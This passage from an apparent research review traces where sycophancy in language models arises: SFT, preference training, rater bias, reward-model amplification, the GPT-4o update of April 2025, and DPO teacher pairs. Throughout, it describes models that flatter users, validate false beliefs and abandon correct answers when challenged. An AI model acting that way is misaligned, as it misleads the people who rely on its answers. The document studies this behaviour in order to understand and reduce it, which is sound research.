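| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
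| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference training, and at least 85% as high as the final model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of the rises were in OLMo 3, and the fourth and largest, 7.2 points, was in Tülu 3's opinion score. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

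Dividing the SFT score by the later score somewhat overstates SFT's importance, because a model with no sycophancy would still score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above that baseline after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the later level, not 92%. For OLMo 3, the SFT checkpoint had reached 68% of the final model's level above the baseline, not 85%.

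The social averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. After DPO, OLMo 3 was more likely to validate people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong (from 74.0% to 87.6%) but less likely to accept their account of the quarrel (from 87.7% to 70.5%). The social score includes only the first of these rates. Averaging all seven rates that Yang and colleagues measured would shrink OLMo 3's rise from 4.0 points to about 1.2 and turn Tülu 3's fall of 0.8 points into a rise of about 1.5. These differences are small, but because of Tülu 3's reversal, preference training would raise five of the nine scores instead of four.

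Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints can also be misleading. SmolLM3 had a midtraining stage between the two, which lowered its pushback score from 65.9% to 24.5%. SFT then raised the score to 53.4%. On opinions, midtraining raised the score to 96.1% and SFT lowered it slightly. Leaving out midtraining therefore makes SFT look harmless on pushback and harmful on opinions, when the opposite is closer to the truth.

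### Which datasets score highest for sycophancy?

To look for the data responsible, Yang and colleagues scored samples from each dataset by plain projection onto a sycophancy direction built from 450 of the opinion questions. They adjusted the scores so that the average training example in each family scored zero.

| Model | Average SFT score | Average score of chosen responses | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
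|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

Preference and SFT data had similar average sycophancy scores in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues argue that SFT exposed the models to more sycophancy overall because they saw many more SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

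Counting examples this way treats an SFT answer and a preference pair as equivalent, although a pair's effect depends on the difference between its two responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. By this measure, the preference data also pushed the models towards sycophancy, but we can't tell from the number of examples whether the SFT data or the preference data had the stronger effect.

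In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems about invented people. In one typical example, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his herd to check a news report. Correct solutions to such problems seem unlikely to teach a model sycophancy. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones are drier. The direction may therefore measure tone or subject matter as well as sycophancy.

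Some evidence suggests that the direction affects sycophancy. Adding it to the models' activations raised a language model judge's sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, the rating rose only from 27.2 to 28.0 at the layer used to score the data. Strong steering also made models answer "Agree" more often even when the user's view was "Disagree". In Tülu 3, using a direction from the base model instead of the final one changed the ranking of datasets almost completely, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18.

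Yang and colleagues did not retrain without the top-scoring datasets, so the scores are only suggestive evidence of where sycophancy came from. The checkpoint tests are better evidence that it appears early.

### Why two studies found such different effects of DPO

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested sycophantic agreement in the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but not in the base models. In OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, then stayed about the same during RLVR. In Tülu 3, it fell from 11.4% to 7.0% and then to 5.3%. They attribute the rise in OLMo 3 to a difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses.

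Blank and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using only questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 11 ways that didn't name another answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." They also tried six challenges that named a wrong answer, which allows a comparison with the other study.

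| Change from SFT to DPO | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |

On their main pushback tests, both studies found that the rate rose in OLMo 3 and fell in Tülu 3. The rise in OLMo 3 was 3.3 points in one study and 19.1 in the other. The smaller rise is barely distinguishable from no change, because its 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

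The wording of the objection probably explains much of the gap. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so DPO had almost no room to increase the rate. Yang and colleagues always named a wrong answer, and their results by subject fit this explanation. From SFT to DPO, the rate fell by 4.5 points from 86.7% on medical questions but rose by 6.6 points from 46.9% on mathematics.

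That still leaves a gap between 6.6 and 19.1 points, and the two tests differ in other ways. In the larger set of tests by Yang and colleagues, half of the messages came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer. Their models could also write up to 756 tokens, enough to work through a calculation again, while Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter as the second answer and allowed only ten tokens for it. Blank and colleagues used only the MMLU questions that every model answered correctly, which were 7.3% of the total and mostly simple. Yang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on whichever questions it had answered correctly, so the set of questions changed from one stage to the next.

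Both sets of figures can therefore be right. DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an easy answer after a bare objection, but even before DPO the model was very likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user supplied. Neither result applies to preference training in general, since DPO made Tülu 3 less sycophantic on both tests.

### Different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages

The high pushback scores of base models need a similar qualification. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, including Tülu 3 and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. In some prompts, a claim about the answer came before the question, and in others the user objected after the model had answered.

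They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let p be the probability the model gives to an answer. Its firmness is the gap

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(answer the user names)

and the push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this gap. The model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

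Suppose one model gives "prime" a probability of 70% and "not prime" 30%, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. A push of 1 toward "not prime" changes its answer. A second model gives "prime" 95% and "not prime" 5%, a gap of 2.94. A push of 2 lowers its confidence in "prime" to 72% but doesn't change its answer. The second model moved twice as far, but a test that counts changed answers would rate it as less sycophantic.

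This matters when comparing training stages because SFT and preference training widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the model and the questions. Later checkpoints therefore changed their answers less often when a claim came before the question, even though the claim shifted their preferences between answers at least as much.

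Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by the push. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and the ranking of sources changed little in later training. Some of this deference may not involve trust at all, because a sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

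The result was different when the user only objected, saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint gave in more often than its base model to equally firm objections. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO lowered the rate, which agrees with the other two studies. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, the rate rose at every stage from SFT onwards.

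When the user named an alternative, however, the Llama base model adopted it about half the time, regardless of how strongly it had favored its own answer. This fits the 59.0% that Yang and colleagues found for the same model. Base models therefore often make errors after pushback when the user supplies a wrong answer, but much less often when the user only expresses doubt.

The evidence on bare objections is still limited. Yao and colleagues could test only three base models in conversation, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter. They also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed their answers about half the time after a bare objection.

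Social validation rises most clearly at SFT. In tests by Yang and colleagues, base models validated users' feelings in 37% to 47% of coherent answers to advice questions, compared with 65% to 84% after SFT. Human advisers did so in 19%. The base figures are uncertain because only 31% to 48% of the base models' answers were coherent and relevant, but the increase is large in all three model families. Base models already accepted questionable premises in 77% to 86% of coherent answers. SFT seems to teach the model to respond with an assistant's warmth, but the tendency to go along with a text's premise is already present before SFT.

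Opinion matching rose most at a different stage in each model: midtraining in SmolLM3, SFT in Tülu 3, and RLVR in OLMo 3. In OLMo 3, RLVR added 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 2.2 from DPO. On political questions alone, RLVR raised the rate from 75.2% to 93.0%. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered general chat, and the feedback on those chats may have rewarded agreement. Checking answers to mathematics problems seems unlikely to have caused the rise, but comparing checkpoints cannot separate its effect from that of the chat feedback because both belong to the same stage.

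### Who wrote the SFT answers?

Even if tests of a model's checkpoints show a clear jump in sycophancy at SFT, the cause could still be another model's preference training. Teacher models wrote much of the SFT data in these pipelines, and those models had already gone through preference training. If that training made a teacher sycophantic, a student could learn the habit during SFT by imitating the teacher's answers.

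The problem extends to OLMo 3's base model, because its midtraining data includes the Tülu 3 SFT answers rewritten as plain text, as well as reasoning written by Gemini and by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but could not test it directly, because the teachers' training recipes are secret. As a first check, they scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies, treating the reply that readers preferred as the chosen one. Both replies scored well below the SFT and preference data, and the chosen reply scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. We can learn little about the teachers from this, because Reddit votes are not the ratings that trained them, and human writing differs in style from the model-written data, which lowers its scores for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

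The PaLM experiments offer some evidence that SFT can raise sycophancy without a preference-trained teacher. Their instruction data came largely from academic language tasks that predate today's chat assistants, yet opinion matching rose. But the experiments did not test social validation, where the jump at SFT is largest and imitation of an assistant's manner seems most likely. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a preference-trained teacher, and compare their sycophancy.

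## Do human ratings teach models to agree with users?

In the checkpoint comparisons, preference training made some models more sycophantic and others less, and much of the behaviour was already present after SFT. Human ratings may still contribute, but only if raters favour agreeable answers more than accuracy justifies, a reward model learns this bias, and optimisation against the reward model makes agreement more common. Researchers have tested each step, though mostly on different data.

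### What predicts a rater's choice?

Most later work starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

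probability that raters choose A over B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight estimated from the raters' choices, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability. If two responses differ in only one feature and its weight is 0.24, raters choose the response with more of it 56% of the time, six percentage points above chance. No single feature moved the probability by much more than that.

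Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though not always the strongest. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so its 23 features probably capture most of what such a model can learn from these ratings.

The regression holds truthfulness constant, so it measures how much agreeing with the user helps a response against an equally truthful one. It doesn't show that raters prefer agreeable falsehoods, and truthfulness had an advantage of its own. To test agreement against truthfulness, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to a user who believed one of them. The first response corrected the user and explained why. The second agreed with the user, and was the one a reward model scored as most persuasive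 out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the false belief, so some of their mistakes probably came from being unable to tell which response was right.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing response above the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing response scored higher 95% of the time. The responses in this second comparison differed in detail as well as truth, so a reward model that simply gave more detailed answers higher scores would produce much the same result.

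Sharma and colleagues also tested how using this reward model to select a model's answers affects sycophancy. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N rose to 32, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake. Yet some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation before the reward model scored it. Answers selected this way were consistently less sycophantic, so the ordinary version was sometimes picking a sycophantic answer when a less sycophantic one was available.

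### Do other datasets show the same bias?

HH-RLHF is only one dataset, and its raters were crowdworkers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers from two models. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

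| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These rates aren't adjusted for length or quality, so they may partly reflect a preference for better writing.

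Agreeing with the user is often right, so the team also split the results by whether the user's claim was valid. The margins varied widely.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF fairly well, at least in these rows, but it describes Chatbot Arena poorly, because the margin there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The margin also rose with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points to 16.3, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The team did not train models on any of these datasets, so the audit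 doesn't show how much sycophancy a given margin would produce.

Advice is a harder case because there is often no false claim to correct. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tests of social validation that Yang and colleagues later ran on training checkpoints. It applied them to preferred and dispreferred responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, drawn from three datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept a questionable premise or to recommend coping instead of action. By these measures, the ratings favoured a gentler manner but not weaker advice. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the study covered four datasets and again found significant but small differences.

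In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find how responses differed, rather than starting from a suspicion about agreement or validation as these other audits did. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set, then learned 32 recurring differences, about four of which applied to any one pair. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated its effect on raters' choices after adjusting for length.

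In Community Alignment, responses that were optimistic and left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often. On Reddit, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance gained 10 percentage points. Other preferences had little to do with flattery. Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals (−31 points) and liked headings, lists and bold type (+19).

The Community Alignment result may not contradict the margin of only 1.5 points in the other audit, because a response can be upbeat without endorsing anything the user claimed, and this feature appeared in only a tenth of pairs. The method is also poorly suited to finding sycophancy in the narrow sense. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and their embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, although whether a response agrees with the user depends on both.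 They caution that the features only correlate with raters' choices, but add that a model can learn from a correlation even if it is not causal.

### Can influence functions find the biased labels?

An audit describes a dataset on average, but to correct the data, a developer needs to know which pairs are at fault. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped the labels on 4.17% of them, roughly 625 pairs, so that the more sycophantic response became the chosen one. They trained a reward model on this data and then tried to find the flipped pairs.

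To do this, they gathered 171 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and objective, then estimated how each training pair had affected the reward model's loss on those 171 pairs. A training pair that raises this loss has pushed the reward model away from objective answers, so they flagged pairs whose influence exceeded a threshold. This method was better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o, which judged the pairs directly, and better than several outlier-detection techniques.

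Flipped labels are easier to find than ordinary bias because they contradict the rest of the data. The researchers therefore also applied the method to the original labels, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. This suggests that the method works on real errors, but 47% is the error rate among flagged pairs, not across the whole dataset. The result also depends on the 171 reference pairs. If they reflect a mistaken idea of objectivity, the method will flag the wrong labels.

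### How a small bias grows during training

A 59% preference for the more agreeable response looks too weak to matter much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation will enlarge such a bias. They consider a prompt that implies a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r(y) be the reward. RLHF raises the reward while penalising the model for moving far from the base model, which here means the model before reinforcement learning. If training reaches the ideal balance between the two, then

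new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

The optimisation strength β is higher when the penalty for moving away is weaker. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the responses the model could already give. Averaging A under the new and old probabilities and subtracting gives the covariance condition:

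change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than correcting ones.

A base model might agree with a false belief 30% of the time and correct it the other 70%, with a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. At strength 1, the weights are e¹ = 2.718 for agreeing and e^0.5 = 1.649 for correcting. Multiplying each weight by its base rate gives 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.7 × 1.649 = 1.154, so the trained model agrees 0.815 / 1.969, or about 41%, of the time. At strength 4, the weights are 54.6 and 7.39, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

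The starting point matters as well as the reward. The table compares this model with one that agrees only 1% of the time.

| Optimisation strength | Starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% |

A model that almost always answers truthfully produces few responses that wrongly agree with the user, so a biased reward has few to reinforce. The same reward can do much more harm to a model that is already sycophantic after SFT.

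When optimisation is weak, the formula reduces to something easier to measure:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, and the mean reward gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. In the example the gap is 0.5, so the estimated rise at strength 1 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points. The exact rise is 11.4 points.

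Under strong optimisation, average reward can be a misleading guide to whether agreement will rise or fall, because the weighting e^(βr) heavily favours rare, high rewards. Suppose that agreeing always gets a reward of 1, while one correction in ten gets 3 and the rest get 0, so corrections average only 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, agreement rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to about 0.1% at β = 4, because the few corrections with a reward of 3 then receive nearly all the weight. Developers could therefore see sycophancy rise early in training and fall later, or the reverse, with the same reward model.

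### Which comparisons create the gap?

Reward models usually learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters choose y over y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Under this assumption, the reward gap of 0.5 in the example means raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. The rate is close to the 59% in two of the audited datasets, although those figures include many cases where the user was right.

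Comparing two agreeing responses tells the reward model nothing about whether agreement is better than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise raters' bias using only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects:

B = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when the mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is positive. If the fit is only approximate, a positive gap is guaranteed only when B exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

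B can be negative even when the agreeing response wins most comparisons. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd, then agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 in the nine ordinary pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so B, their average, is about −0.09, and the reward model learns to score correction slightly higher on average. Most audits report only how often the more agreeable response wins, so they can get the direction of the effect wrong.

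### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, where

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the base model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. In the example, λ is 0.5 at either strength. The penalty brings the reward for agreeing down to 0.5, level with correcting, and agreement returns to 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model does, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the reward taught about other qualities.

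The penalty only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so if a model agreed with them 30% of the time after SFT, it would still do so. Applying the penalty also requires a detector that recognises when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. The model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by hinting at agreement without stating it. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

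### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To see how often the gap is positive in practice, Shapira and colleagues reused Sharma and colleagues' factual questions, in which the user suggests an answer or asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

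Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreement did on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" than for suggested answers. The overall effect on a model would also depend on how large the differences in reward were.

The team then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on those with a negative gap. Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the test also showed that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change for another's. A version of that second model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint.

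The different instructions may have distorted the measured gaps. A model told to support the user probably also writes in a warmer and more confident style, and a reward model may score that style higher whatever the answer. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment.

### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

A rater may choose a response that agrees with the user out of kindness or because the rater shares the user's false belief. Shared false beliefs should be the most common when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic rewards than ratings by independent people, but have not tested this. A test would have both groups rate the same responses to the same prompts, then compare B between the groups.

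Evidence from existing datasets is limited and conflicting. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own questions, and their preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was the strongest in the audit. But Movva and colleagues note that Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, and those annotators slightly preferred responses that resisted such claims. The responses also differ, because Chatbot Arena usually pairs two different models while Community Alignment asks one model for four answers with diverse values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress during rating work shifts what raters prefer, but this is so far untested.

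### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of sycophancy blamed on a reward signal, users rated answers to their own prompts. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

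On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

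As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal rewards correction 0.2 more than agreement on average, while the thumbs signal rewards agreement 0.4 more than correction. With the primary signal alone, the mean reward gap (agreement minus correction) is −0.2, and training reduces sycophancy. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the gap becomes 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.04, and training increases sycophancy because the primary signal, now weighted at 60%, no longer outweighs the thumbs signal's bias toward agreement.

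OpenAI's explanation fits the theory but is weak evidence that thumbs ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI wrote that each of these changes "may have played a part". It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the same model without the thumbs signal. It had tested each change individually and found it beneficial, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so those results could not show which change was responsible.

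Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company used thumbs ratings, among other measures, in such trials. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on their ratings.

### A controlled test of a reward signal

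The automated-judge experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues was controlled, unlike the GPT-4o case, because only the judge's grading rubric differed between training runs. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each of 20 values, following instructions that did not mention sycophancy. But the rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

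For all 20 values, the model trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained towards its opposite. The average difference reached 2.95 percentage points. It grew gradually, from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500, as one would expect if optimisation were amplifying a bias in the reward. Part of the difference arose because rubrics for the opposite values made the model less sycophantic than a neutral judge did. Rubrics that emphasised the values raised inappropriate agreement by only about two points compared with the neutral judge, from 37.9% to 39.9%.

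The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 randomly chosen values, instead of values picked because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. This time, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

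## Can preference data with no sycophancy in it still teach sycophancy?

DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Human ratings can't explain this, because no person rated the pairs in its DPO dataset. Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the teacher models that wrote the responses. Although the pairs contained almost no sycophancy, the student model became much more or much less sycophantic depending on which teacher wrote the chosen responses and which wrote the rejected ones.

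The dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth its size, wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large parts separately, then measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected without suggesting a different one.

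| Preference data | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |

### Why developers pair a strong model with a weak one

Pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's is called delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a model can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between two responses, even if it could already write something better than either.

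An experiment with bold section headings demonstrated this. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. But DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO with the labels swapped lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three sections on both sides left the original average almost unchanged. The model had learned from the difference within each pair to use more sections, even though no answer in the training data had more than three.

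Delta learning also takes fewer resources, because developers can use model size as a stand-in for quality instead of having a judge rate the responses. Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's benchmark results using chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues had another reason to use delta learning in the reasoning version of OLMo 3. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made OLMo 3 worse, but it could still learn something useful from the contrast between the same kind of reasoning and poorer responses.

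### What DPO learns from two teachers

In its basic form, DPO treats the change in a response's probability as the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the SFT checkpoint, and β controls how close the model stays to that checkpoint. Training makes the reward higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Given two responses, y and y′, the odds that C wrote y and R wrote y′, and not the other way round, are

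[p_C(y) · p_R(y′)] / [p_C(y′) · p_R(y)]

The reward that best predicts the labels is therefore log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)], plus a constant. It depends only on how much more likely teacher C is than teacher R to write the response, not on the response's quality. If C uses a certain opening in 30% of its responses and R in 3%, the opening alone adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the reward, whereas it would add nothing if both used it 30% of the time.

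Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single trait predicts the label when the same two teachers write every pair:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_C − p_R|

Here p_C and p_R are the shares of each teacher's responses that have the trait. In the example, the chosen response can be identified from the opening alone 63.5% of the time. Drawing the responses from many models weakens this clue, because the model that favours the opening then sometimes writes the rejected response, but adding more pairs from the same teachers does not. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 81% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and used a judge. They studied length and formatting, not sycophancy, but their argument is a reason to think the GPT-judged pairs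 might pass on less of any one model's character.

However, the mathematics covers only rewards for responses to prompts like those in the dataset, and almost none of those prompts contain an objection to an earlier answer. Something the student learned from ordinary requests must have changed how it responds to objections.

### Which teachers make the student sycophantic?

To find out which differences between teachers matter, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts. They then trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers. Both teachers in a pair always came from the same family. The table shows some of the results. The numbers in brackets are each teacher's own rate of dropping correct answers.

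| Teacher for chosen responses | Teacher for rejected responses | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

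The first and last rows use the same prompts and responses, but reversing the labels lowered the student's rate of giving in from 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text) to 0.6%, well below its initial 12.5%. The original labels made the student far more likely to give in than either teacher, much as DPO on answers with two or three bold sections produced answers with 81.

Across the teacher pairs, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the student's rate (R² = 0.76). Blank and colleagues conclude that the student picks up the teachers' sycophancy.

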